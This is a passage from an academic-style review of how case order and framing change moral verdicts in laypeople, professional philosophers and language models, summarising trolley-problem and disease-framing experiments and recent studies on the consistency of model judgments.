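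Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed a different explanation, based on how people picture the causes and effects in a case. In Switch, turning the switch saves the five and kills the one by separate paths. Push has only one path, because the bystander saves the five by means of the victim's death. People who start with Push attend to the path from the act to the death. They then notice the similar path in Switch, which makes turning the switch look worse. People who start with Switch attend to the path from the act to the rescue, which bypasses the death. Push contains no such path, so they have nothing to transfer.

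The usual pair of cases can't distinguish these explanations, because Push is both the more upsetting case and the one with a single causal path. Wiegmann and Waldmann therefore paired Push with a case in which the agent pushes five people off the track to save them, and the train goes on to kill someone further along. They found no order effect, as the causal theory predicted. If lingering horror were enough to produce one, judging Push first should have lowered approval of this rescue. Mihailov and colleagues warn against drawing a strong conclusion from this one example.

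People may also change their second verdict to make it consistent with their first. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel suggest that this might work in only one direction because we usually feel that a prohibition needs a justification, but rarely that a permission does. For example, parents think of a reason when they forbid a child to play with knives, but they don't explain why she is allowed to breathe. Similarly, a person who condemns pushing may think "you must not kill an innocent person", and then find that this principle also rules out turning the switch. A person who first permits turning the switch may not have thought of any principle, so nothing commits her to permitting pushing.

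On this view, carry-over should depend on the reason for the verdict as well as the verdict. Someone who condemns pushing because she accepts double effect has no reason to change her verdict on Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues collected only ratings, so they couldn't check this. They also think emotion and principle may work together, so that a principle carries over only when a strong feeling supports it.

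This explanation also doesn't easily fit the case in which the agent pushes five people to safety. A rule against killing the innocent seems to apply to the person further along the track, so people who had just condemned Push should have judged the rescue more harshly. Perhaps they didn't think of the rescue as a killing.

### Replacing people with teacups

Mihailov and colleagues tried to remove the emotion while keeping the causal structure. In one case, a toy train is about to run through five teacups, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would break one cup. In the other, a toy truck is about to wreck five cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw another cup at it. The emotional explanation predicts no order effect, since people have little reason to feel horror at either act, whereas the causal explanation predicts the usual asymmetry.

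They asked one group whether the act would break a household rule against breaking teacups, and another group whether the agent should do it. They also ran a version with human victims that replaced Push with a trapdoor case like Drop. In another version, some participants said whether the act broke a rule against killing. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Cases | Question | Effect on Switch of judging it second | Effect on the other case of judging it second |
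|---|---|---|---|
| People, pushing | Should the agent act? | Less approval (0.60 and 0.69 in two experiments) | None found |
| People, trapdoor | Should the agent act? | None found | None found |
| Teacups | Does the act break the rule? | None found | None found |
| Teacups | Should the agent act? | Less approval (0.45) | More approval (0.27) |
| People, pushing | Does the act break the rule? | Borderline: more say it does (0.29) | None found |

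Mihailov and colleagues interpret the trapdoor experiment as showing an order effect, because people distinguished the two cases more sharply when Switch came first. But judgments of each case on its own did not change significantly, so the evidence is fairly weak. The trapdoor case also involves killing somebody, which participants may still find upsetting.

The teacup cases are a better test, and their results conflict with both explanations. When people judged whether the act broke the household rule, order made no difference, as the emotional explanation predicts and the causal one does not. When they judged what the agent should do, order did make a difference, which is hard to attribute to horror at a broken cup. People approved less of diverting the train after they had judged throwing a cup, but they also approved more of throwing a cup after they had judged diverting the train, and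 the causal explanation cannot account for that second change.

Mihailov and colleagues conclude that their results support the causal theory overall, provided it takes account of what is at stake. Objects don't have rights that limit what we may do with them, so people may care only about how many cups survive and ignore how the damage comes about. That could explain why the asymmetry went away, but not why an effect in both directions replaced it. They call this symmetrical effect a puzzle and suggest that the first rating may have served as an anchor, pulling the next one towards it.

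Consistency would explain the symmetrical effect more naturally. Someone who approves of breaking one cup with a lever to save five has little reason to refuse to throw the cup instead, so she may feel bound to approve of that too. With human victims she has a strong reason to refuse, so she doesn't carry her approval over from Switch to Push. But this explanation is after the fact, and consistency should also have affected answers to the question about the household rule, where order made no difference.

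An effect with teacups shows that order can matter without strong emotion. But when the victims are people, some of Push's influence may still come from the horror it arouses.

### Stated principles and counterexamples

*The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment* (Lombrozo, 2009) gives some indirect evidence about emotion. Lombrozo asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, to rate how permissible the acts in Switch and Push were on a scale from 1 to 6. A third of them judged only Switch, a third judged only Push, and a third read both cases before rating either. In this last group, people rated Switch 4.59 on average if they saw it first and 3.80 if they saw Push first.

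People who judged Switch alone gave it 4.42, so those who read Switch and then Push before rating Switch were no harsher than people who had never seen Push. They probably rated the cases in the order they read them. If so, they had just read about pushing a man off a bridge when they rated Switch, and this didn't lower their rating. Approval of Switch may therefore fall because people have already judged Push, which consistency would explain better than lingering emotion.

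Lombrozo also asked participants about six kinds of act, including lying, torture and murder. For each, they could answer that it is never permissible, that it is permissible if it does more good than harm, or that it is obligatory if it does more good than harm. She divided participants at the median score, calling the higher scorers *consequentialists*, who judge acts by their results, and the lower scorers *deontologists*, who hold to rules or duties. The labels are loose, because they depend on a median split and most participants gave a mixture of answers.

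She found that these commitments change the effect of seeing both cases. Consequentialists who read both cases rated Switch lower and Push higher than consequentialists who read only one, while deontologists gave much the same ratings either way. She didn't test whether these commitments also change the order effect, but doing so would be a useful test of the consistency explanation. If that explanation is right, people who say that murder is never permissible should show the larger order effect, because they already have a principle that could carry over from Push to Switch.

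Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied how people's belief in a moral principle changes when they consider a case that conflicts with it. Most people agree that in matters of life and death one should always take "whatever means necessary" to save the most lives. The counterexample was Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person for his organs. Nearly everyone thinks killing him would be wrong.

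In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories and then used an unnumbered slider to rate their agreement with several statements, including this principle. Those whose last story was Transplant agreed with the principle less than those who had read a different set of stories. Among the people who came back about six hours later, the difference was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

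The second experiment added people who weren't asked about the principle until the later session. They too agreed with it less if they had read Transplant that morning. About 67 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read Transplant would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen person who had, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Among people who had already answered the question once, the figure after the delay was about 80 percent. Perhaps stating an opinion makes it last longer, but the groups were small and the difference may be due to chance.

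Horne and colleagues doubt that a feeling about an imaginary surgeon would last six hours. They also doubt that people only wanted to look consistent, because other stories and statements disguised the purpose of the study. The study's main weakness is that about two thirds of the participants never came back. Those who returned had given much the same ratings in the first session as those who dropped out, but Horne and colleagues couldn't check this for people who hadn't yet rated the principle. Reading Transplant may also have changed how people understood the statement, since someone who agrees to "whatever means necessary" may not have thought of killing a patient until then.

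If people do give up the principle, that would help explain why approval doesn't carry over from Switch to Push. Someone who turns the switch to save the most lives seems committed to pushing as well. If she then can't accept pushing, she can weaken the principle instead of changing her verdict. Someone who starts with Push weakens the principle before she reaches Switch, and then has less reason to turn the switch. Horne and colleagues didn't test that last step, because they didn't ask for a verdict on a second dilemma.

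### How far verdicts move when the order stays the same

People also change their verdicts when nothing about the experiment changes. In *How stable are moral judgments*, each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order in both sessions, so order can't explain why an average of 14 percent changed sides. After another six to eight days, 241 of them returned for a third session. This time 43 percent changed their rating of a typical dilemma, and 12 percent changed sides.

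Most of this movement doesn't seem to come from better reasoning. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again before the third, although we might expect a considered change of mind to last. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

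Ordinary drift in people's judgments can't easily explain the order effect, because people drift in both directions. If as many people turn against an act as start to approve of it, the group's overall verdict stays the same, so drift wouldn't create a 36-point gap between two randomly assigned groups. But an experimenter who asks the same person about Switch alone one week and after Push the next needs a comparison group that sees the same order both times.

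The rate of drift also depends on the case. Between the first two sessions, 20 percent of people switched sides on the least stable dilemma, compared with 10 percent on a version of Push and 8 percent on Transplant. So the judgments that are hard to shift with an earlier case also seem to be the more stable ones from week to week. This may be partly because people who strongly condemn an act have to move further to cross the middle of the scale.

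### Order and agreement

The individual counts reported by Wiegmann and colleagues also show that people were more likely to give Push and Switch the same verdict when Push came first. Of the 25 people who began with Push, 22 (88 percent) gave both cases the same verdict, with 17 opposing action in both and five approving it in both. Of the 25 who began with Switch, 14 (56 percent) gave both the same verdict, with eight opposing action and six approving it.

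When each case was judged first, 68 percent of people approved of turning the switch and 20 percent approved of pushing. With those approval rates, the ceiling formula from the first section allows at most 52 percent of people to give the same verdict on both cases. Agreement was about that high when Switch came first, as if nearly everyone had kept the verdicts they would have given separately. It was far higher when Push came first, because people who opposed pushing went on to oppose the switch as well. Only three people in the Push-first group (12 percent) gave different verdicts on the two cases, which is about the same as the share of people who reverse their verdict on a single unchanged dilemma from one week to the next.

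The two verdicts therefore agree more often when Push comes first than when it comes second. Agreement would fall below the level for separate verdicts only if judging the first case moved the second verdict away from the first, and judging Switch first didn't do that to Push. Depending on the order, an experimenter who uses only one could report that people nearly always treat the two cases alike, or that they do so only a little more than half the time. If she randomises the order and reports only the average, she gets 72 percent, which doesn't match the rate for either order.

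## Order and framing experiments on professional philosophers

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. A student who condemns turning the switch just after condemning the push may never have considered how the two acts differ. A professional philosopher has probably taught both cases and knows the principles that might separate them. If understanding these principles kept verdicts stable, the order of the cases would affect philosophers less, and specialists in ethics least of all.

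Philosophers often test moral theories against their own verdicts on invented cases, so it matters to them whether order and wording change those verdicts. When experiments showed such effects in laypeople, some philosophers replied that their training protects them, a reply known as the expertise defence. Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, illustrates it with mathematics, where laypeople's poor intuitions about infinite series don't lead anyone to distrust the professionals. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, explain that the defence must show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

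### The same effect with and without training

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared people with a graduate degree in philosophy, people with an advanced degree in another subject, and people with no advanced degree. The philosophers included 91 who had a doctorate and listed ethics as an area of specialisation or competence. Participants rated cases on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many gave both cases in a double-effect pair the same rating, the stricter of the two standards of agreement described in the first section.

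| | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced degree | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Advanced degree in another subject | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Chance alone could easily produce the differences between the groups. If about half of the 91 ethicists saw each order, their 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points. So the table doesn't show that ethicists are easier to sway than other people, and it doesn't rule out that training helps a little.

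Order also affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups in the pairs on act and omission and on moral luck. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman combined all three kinds of pair, the philosophers' order effects were slightly larger than the other groups', but the difference could again have been due to chance.

Their 2015 study used a new sample from American universities of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch together with either Push or Drop, the version with the trap door. The ratings below combine both groups and run from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad).

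| | Average when judged first | Average when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch shifted by a full point when it came after Push, from the good side of the scale to slightly bad. Push was rated slightly more acceptable after Switch, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The smaller experiments in the previous section could easily have missed a shift of that size, so order may affect both cases, but Switch more strongly.

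When Switch came first, 24 percent of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. Equal ratings for Push and Switch were much less common than in 2012, but the gap between the two orders was again about 20 points. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in the size of the order effect, and their sample was large enough that they would very probably have detected even a small difference. In one simpler analysis, the effect looked slightly smaller among philosophers (p = 0.08).

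### Reflection, expertise and stable opinions

Perhaps the philosophers had answered too quickly to use their training, so in 2015 half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. They also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each scenario before answering. A philosopher who followed these instructions while reading Switch might well have thought of Push before giving a verdict.

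The instructions to reflect raised the median time spent on the first case from 49 seconds to 98, and on the second from 34 to 66. Participants who had to reflect judged Push and especially Drop more harshly, and only 39 percent gave both of their cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the order effect was no smaller, and whether participants distinguished between the cases still depended on which one they had read first.

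Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for philosophers who might be less affected by order. Of the philosophers in the study, 77 percent said they were familiar with trolley problems and double effect, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion on these issues beforehand, and 20 percent claimed expertise in them. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated both cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 percent of all other philosophers.

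These results do not show that specialising in ethics makes people worse at this. The difference between the two groups of philosophers was not quite significant, and it was one of eleven such comparisons. The analysis included only 99 ethics specialists, so their gap of 30 points could plausibly be as small as 12. Still, a gap of 30 points means that at least 30 percent of them would have answered differently in this respect if they had seen the cases in the other order.

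Schwitzgebel and Cushman say these results surprised them. In their data, they found no level of expertise at which order stopped mattering, but they still suspect that one exists. They doubt, for example, that Judith Jarvis Thomson would have rated Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other.

### Two descriptions of the same disaster

The second part of the 2015 study used a problem adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Wavering on it is less defensible than wavering on Push and Switch, which are arguably hard cases. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average, but B is riskier.

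Other participants read the same problem described in terms of deaths. If A is chosen, 600 people will die, while B has a one in four chance that nobody will die and a three in four chance that all 800 will. The options are the same in both versions, so a person who prefers A in one version and B in the other contradicts herself by Demaree-Cotton's test, if she reads the numbers as exact.

Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the risky programme when the problem described people being saved, and 79 percent did when it described people dying. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. The philosophers' gap was slightly but not significantly wider. It was no smaller among philosophers who had the forced delay or those who claimed expertise in framing effects.

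Each person then answered a similar problem with the other wording. Those who had started with the disease read about a nuclear accident, and those who had started with the accident read about the disease. Their second answers were closer to the answers people had given to the first wording. Someone who had chosen the safe programme to save lives may have noticed that the second problem had the same structure and decided to be consistent. That would be sensible, but her choice would still depend on which description she read first.

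The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". The two descriptions would then differ, and it would make sense to prefer the safe programme under the first and the risky one under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect whether the problem came first or second. They would also expect a smaller effect among experts, who should know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

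### Principles that follow the cases

At the end of the 2012 study, participants said whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing double effect. Among the philosophers, 62 percent of those who had judged Switch before Push endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who had judged Push first.

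Philosophers who saw Push first were more likely to treat the two acts alike, and then more likely to reject the principle of double effect, which distinguishes them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the orders at random, so about the same share of each group should have believed in double effect at the start. If philosophers had reached their verdicts by applying principles they already held, about the same share of each group should also have endorsed it at the end. Each philosopher's verdicts might still have been consistent with the principle she endorsed. But if she chose that principle to fit verdicts that order had already influenced, the consistency is no evidence that the principle guided her verdicts.

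According to Rini, the gap was even larger when the orders of the double-effect and moral luck pairs were considered together. About two thirds of philosophers endorsed double effect under one combination of orders and less than a third under another. This is odd, because a philosopher who wants her principle to match her trolley verdicts has no reason to consider her verdicts on drunk drivers. Perhaps having just treated one pair of cases alike makes people more willing to deny other distinctions, but the experimenters had not predicted the result.

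Order affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of the moral luck principle, but not of the act-omission distinction. Among non-philosophers, it affected endorsement of only the act-omission distinction out of these three.

The 2015 study did not replicate the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59 percent endorsed the principle, compared with 62 percent of those who saw Push or Drop first. The confidence interval rules out a difference as large as the 16 points found in 2012. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that, unlike the earlier study, the 2015 study placed framing problems between the trolley cases and the question about principles, had no luck or omission cases, and instructed half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were both in conditions close to the original and unfamiliar with earlier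 research on philosophers' answers, too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke.

The later study did find that the choice of cases influenced the principles philosophers endorsed. Philosophers were asked whether harming one person for the sake of several others is better or worse when done in a personal, face-to-face way than when done less personally. Most thought it made no difference. Of those who had read about the trap door, 32 percent called the personal way better and 10 percent called it worse, compared with 22 and 16 percent of those who had read about the push. Reading about the push seems to have made personal harm look worse in general.

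Non-philosophers endorsed double effect more often after Push (60 percent) than after Drop (50 percent), although the victim's body stops the trolley in both. They may have wanted to explain why Push seemed so much worse than Switch, and used the principle the questionnaire offered. The evidence that recent cases can influence the principles people endorse is therefore stronger than the evidence that philosophers' principles depend on the order of the cases.

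### Where ethicists did better

Many irrelevant factors besides order and the framing of the disease problem might influence a verdict. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five irrelevant factors in a large online experiment. They assigned each person to wording expected either to raise agreement with a moral claim in all five scenarios or to lower it.

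In the scenario called Focus, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can draw it towards himself by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. One group rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five being saved. For the other group, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. Both groups had already read about all six people, so neither ending added information.

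Prospect was a version of the disease problem. Accounting tested whether people treat equal gains and losses differently depending on how they group them, and Decoy tested whether adding an alternative changes the ratings of the others. Perspective tested whether it matters if the person answering or someone else performs the act. In the table, "weak" means that an effect was significant only by a more lenient test for a difference in the predicted direction.

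| | Moral philosophers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | None found | Clear |
| Prospect | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | None found | None found |
| Decoy | Weak | Weak |

Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have a genuine advantage in Focus. Their result is probably the best evidence so far that training in ethics can protect people from an irrelevant influence, but it isn't very strong. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. Across all five scenarios, the framing effect was larger for laypeople, but not significantly. Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for testing five effects, and they accept that the Focus result would not be significant if they had, although one of them would bet that it will replicate.

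If philosophers do have this advantage, it may come from reading the case more carefully. A layperson might take the words about killing the fisherman as a hint that Carl wants him dead, and judge Carl accordingly. As Horvath and Wiegmann say, nothing in the story supports this reading, so philosophers who ignored the hint would at least have understood the case better.

The result for Perspective also weakens some earlier evidence against the philosophers. Tobia and colleagues had found that the proportion of philosophers endorsing an act differed by about 25 percentage points depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Laypeople differed in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group in their larger experiment.

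Horvath, Wiegmann and Meyer reported in 2020 that irrelevant options influence moral philosophers too. This matters for joint choices, such as the one between diverting and dropping, because they add an option to each case.

Horvath and Wiegmann suggest that the expertise defence might still work case by case, with experiments establishing which influences philosophers resist and when. But philosophers could not then rely on their training in general. They would need data on each kind of case, and the data on order are not in their favour.

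### Why philosophers don't just repeat their old answers

Rini thinks the results on order should puzzle everyone, including people who reject the expertise defence. A philosopher who has taught Push and Switch for years already has an answer to each. When she sees them again in a survey, the obvious response is to report that answer, and a remembered answer shouldn't depend on which case came first. Order may have influenced her when she first formed her opinion, but it isn't obvious how it could now.

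Rini considers four explanations of the order effect in the 2012 study. Some participants may not have been real experts. Some may have been too inattentive to recognise the cases. Others may never have formed an opinion, and gave one only because the survey forced them to. The rest may have opinions that change from one occasion to the next. She argues that only the last explanation could threaten the expertise defence, and only if these philosophers don't realise that their opinions are unstable. A philosopher who knows that she wavers about Switch can avoid building a theory on it.

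The 2015 study, which cites her argument, makes the first two explanations less likely. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took addresses from philosophy department websites, and 94 percent of the philosophers who answered reported a doctorate in philosophy. Those in the reflection condition typically spent more than a minute and a half on the first case, and the order effect was no smaller among them.

The third explanation has more support. Rini notes that in a large survey of professional philosophers, only about 48 percent gave a straightforward answer about whether to turn the switch. The rest chose options such as leaning towards one side or denying that there was a fact of the matter. But if a lack of settled opinions explained the order effect, philosophers who claimed to have had a stable opinion should have been less affected, and they weren't. Their answers also count against Rini's suggestion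 that philosophers know when their opinions are unstable.

She based that suggestion on a 2010 study by Jennifer Cole Wright, who found that order affected laypeople's judgments less when they were confident in them. Wright's participants reported their confidence in a particular judgment, whereas the philosophers said whether they had held a stable opinion about a whole topic. A philosopher can be certain that the doctrine of double effect is true and still be unsure how bad it is to turn the switch. Philosophers may also dislike calling any of their professional opinions unstable. So the 2015 result is evidence that philosophers lack this self-knowledge, but asking them how confident they were in each rating would have been a better test.

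Rini also points out that the experiments did not show order effects in most philosophers. She takes the 42-point gap in endorsement of double effect to mean that order influenced 42 percent of them. As with Demaree-Cotton's calculation in the first section, 42 percent is the smallest share that fits the figures, and the true share could be well over half.

A survey may also not capture what philosophers do when they work. The expertise defence, as Rini understands it, covers only *considered judgments*, John Rawls's term for judgments that are confident, made in good conditions, and stable over time. A philosopher might spend months on a paper about Switch, and a minute and a half with an online questionnaire is a poor substitute for that. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, takes the experimental challenge seriously but defends the standard methods of normative ethics against it,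 partly by asking what expertise with thought experiments requires.

Rini proposes asking the same philosophers about the same cases at two different times, measuring their confidence and letting them say that they have no settled view. Nobody had done this when she wrote. Such a study would also measure how often philosophers' answers ordinarily change over time, which the order experiments do not, and this rate could be compared with the one for laypeople.

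### Learning from the first case

All of this assumes that the order of two cases is irrelevant to how they should be judged. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that it is often relevant. Someone who reads Push first has already thought about another case when she reaches Switch. If she learned something about killing from Push, she may be right to judge Switch differently than if she had read it first.

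They call a difference of this kind an *updating effect*. A *genuine ordering effect* is one that remains after everyone has seen all the cases. Both groups have then considered the same material in a different order, so it is much less obvious that learning could justify the difference. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, a person who learns A and then B should end up with the same beliefs as a person who learns B and then A.

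The distinction creates a dilemma for anyone who argues that judgments affected by order are unreliable. There is plenty of evidence for updating effects, but changing one's mind after considering something new is not a sign of unreliability. Horne and Livengood find little evidence for genuine ordering effects. They add that perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning are also sensitive to order, so by the same argument we would have to distrust nearly everything we believe.

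The last point is weaker than it seems, because how much we should distrust a judgment depends on how much order changes it. A slight effect of order on how long a sound seems to last is no reason to stop trusting our hearing. But in the 2015 study, the average verdict on turning the switch was good in one order and slightly bad in another.

The distinction between the two kinds of effect is more damaging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected each rating as soon as the participant had read the case, so the order effects on Switch are updating effects in Horne and Livengood's sense. People who read Switch first may have come to think worse of it after reading Push, but by then they had already answered. The question about double effect is the one that came after both cases, and so could reveal a genuine ordering effect in philosophers. It did so in 2012 but not in 2015. (Lombrozo's experiment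 on laypeople, who read both cases before rating either, is better evidence of one.)

Learning is still an unlikely explanation for the philosophers' verdicts. Most of them had known the trolley problem for years, so they had already had the chance to learn whatever they could about Switch from Push. If they had learned that turning the switch is worse than it looks, those who saw Switch first should have judged it as harshly as those who saw Push first. The effect should also have been smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases if learning caused it, but it was not.

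A case can also remind people of something they already know. A philosopher who has just pictured a man falling in front of a trolley may give more weight to the death on the side track, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. But then her verdict on Switch depends on what she happens to have in mind. The instructions to think of variants should have reminded the other philosophers of Push too, but did not reduce the difference.

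An experimenter could distinguish learning from instability by asking for both ratings again at the end. If people learn something about Switch from Push, those who began with Switch should lower their rating of it, and the two groups' final ratings should match.

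## Language models asked separately, in sequence and jointly

A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can give the same model the same two cases separately, in sequence and jointly, and see whether its verdicts change.

### Three questionnaire modes

The single-item, sequential and battery modes that Kreutner and colleagues distinguish correspond to separate, sequential and joint presentation. The battery mode matches joint presentation only loosely, because the model writes all its answers in a single reply, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Both cases are in the model's context when it writes each verdict, but the second verdict also depends on the first. Unlike a person filling in a paper form, the model can't go back and change its first answer. A model that reasons before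 it replies can at least try out both verdicts beforehand.

Battery mode uses fewer tokens and less time, which gives researchers a reason to prefer it. Kreutner and colleagues measured both on a survey of 16 questions, with the model playing one respondent at a time. The model read 8,216 tokens per respondent in sequential mode, 4,288 in single-item mode and 723 in battery mode. The full run took about nine and a half hours in sequential mode and just over an hour and a half in battery mode. A researcher may well choose a mode because it is faster, and then report the answers as if the mode made no difference.

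### Moral cases asked one at a time

Asking a model about each case separately shows how much its verdicts vary without carry-over from one case to the next, though it can't reveal the carry-over itself. Anyone who claims that a shared context makes a model more consistent needs to measure this variation for comparison.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports the highest figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78 percent within a single ethical framework. The researchers tested three small models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of four scenarios, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. No prompt named its framework. Each model gave three answers per scenario and framework, and the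 researchers checked every pair of those answers for contradictions.

The 78 percent comes from one scenario under deontology, in which your mother has dementia and wakes up every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and you tell her that he is at the grocery store. Seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted, including all three for Llama and two of three for each of the other models. The three pairs from each model are not independent, because one answer that conflicts with two matching answers produces two conflicting pairs. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18 percent.

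The prompts differed by more than their wording, because they were about opposite acts and each included an argument against its act. One was about whether it is morally correct to lie to your mother, with the argument that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. The other was about whether it is morally correct to tell her the truth, with the argument that this puts a rigid rule above your duty to protect her. A model that answers them inconsistently may be following whichever argument it was just given.

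The scoring was also strict. Software agents based on Google's Gemini models worked with human annotators to translate each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. In the researchers' example, Llama wrote in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term consequences. The researchers counted this as a conflict, although neither answer condemns anything the other permits. They would probably have found fewer conflicts if they had compared only the verdicts.

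Each model answered each prompt once, so some of the conflicts may also have appeared if the same prompt had been run twice. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that they used separate prompts and that models may behave differently in a dialogue.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked the same question repeatedly. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eleven altered versions of each. Three versions changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Two retold the story, one in the first person without the forum's jargon and one in the third person. The other six added a remark that might sway a judge, for instance that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

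Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions and 35,268 on the originals. Every prompt contained one dilemma, and the model chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information.

When the researchers asked about an unaltered post three times, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of posts, depending on the model. Trivial changes to a post altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, hardly more than asking again would. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent.

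These retellings are a better test of consistency than Switch and Push, because the same people do the same things in both versions. By Demaree-Cotton's test, a model's verdicts contradict each other if the narrator is blamed in one version and excused in the other, unless the point of view is morally relevant. Both versions come from the same post and leave out the same things, so the narrator's motive to omit details of her own quarrel is not a reason to judge them differently.

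A model's verdicts were also most likely to change on posts where they were already least consistent. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. Verdicts changed most easily on posts where nobody was to blame. If the same holds when cases share a context, an earlier case should most influence verdicts that already vary between fresh conversations.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then kept the texts fixed and changed how they asked. They had the model explain itself before giving a verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the request, or left the instructions out and had another model classify the reply. In a sample of 1,200 texts, the protocols with a fixed list of verdicts produced the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time. A model gave the same verdict under all three protocols only 35.7 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from classifying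 the free replies, since two human annotators agreed on only 66 percent of a sample of 100, which deliberately overrepresented ambiguous replies.

These figures matter for any comparison of modes, because changing the mode usually changes the format too. For example, a model asked several questions together writes a list of verdicts instead of a single one. If moving the instructions is enough to change a verdict, a difference between separate and joint presentation may have little to do with the second case.

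### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

Some experiments show a model two wrongs together and ask only which is worse. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used this question to test whether a model's choices fit a ranking. Choices can come from a consistent ranking only if they are *transitive*, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C.

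Each wrong was a one-sentence story about someone violating one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers built six sets of seven violations, ranging from severe to mild, and each set made 21 pairs. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which reasoned before answering. The models had to reply with "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability of each reply instead of sampling many answers.

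They gave every pair in both orders, so each violation appeared once as the first situation and once as the second. Five models, six levels of severity and two orders make 60 sets of choices.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits, with the worse-ranked violation chosen at least half the time | 36 |
| One ranking fits, with the worse-ranked violation chosen at least 90 percent of the time | 8 |
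| Choices fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

Six of the eight sets that passed the strict test came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices have only partial and unstable structure. That is fair, but 36 sets is far more than chance would produce, since coin tosses for the 21 pairs would form a ranking less than once in 400 tries.

A model could also produce a ranking without weighing anything. Suppose the experimenter always lists the principles in the same order, so that physical care comes before fairness and fairness before loyalty. A model that always answers "1" would then produce a perfectly consistent ranking. Presenting every pair in reverse order exposes this, because the ranking reverses too. Grok's ranking came close to reversing in one set. In the original order, it ranked the violation of physical care worst and the violation of emotional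 care second least bad. In the reversed order, the two swapped places.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or which choices conflicted with it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is a strict test, because a ranking counts as different even if only two neighbouring principles swap places. But in eight of the 30, a ranking fitted the choices in only one of the two orders.

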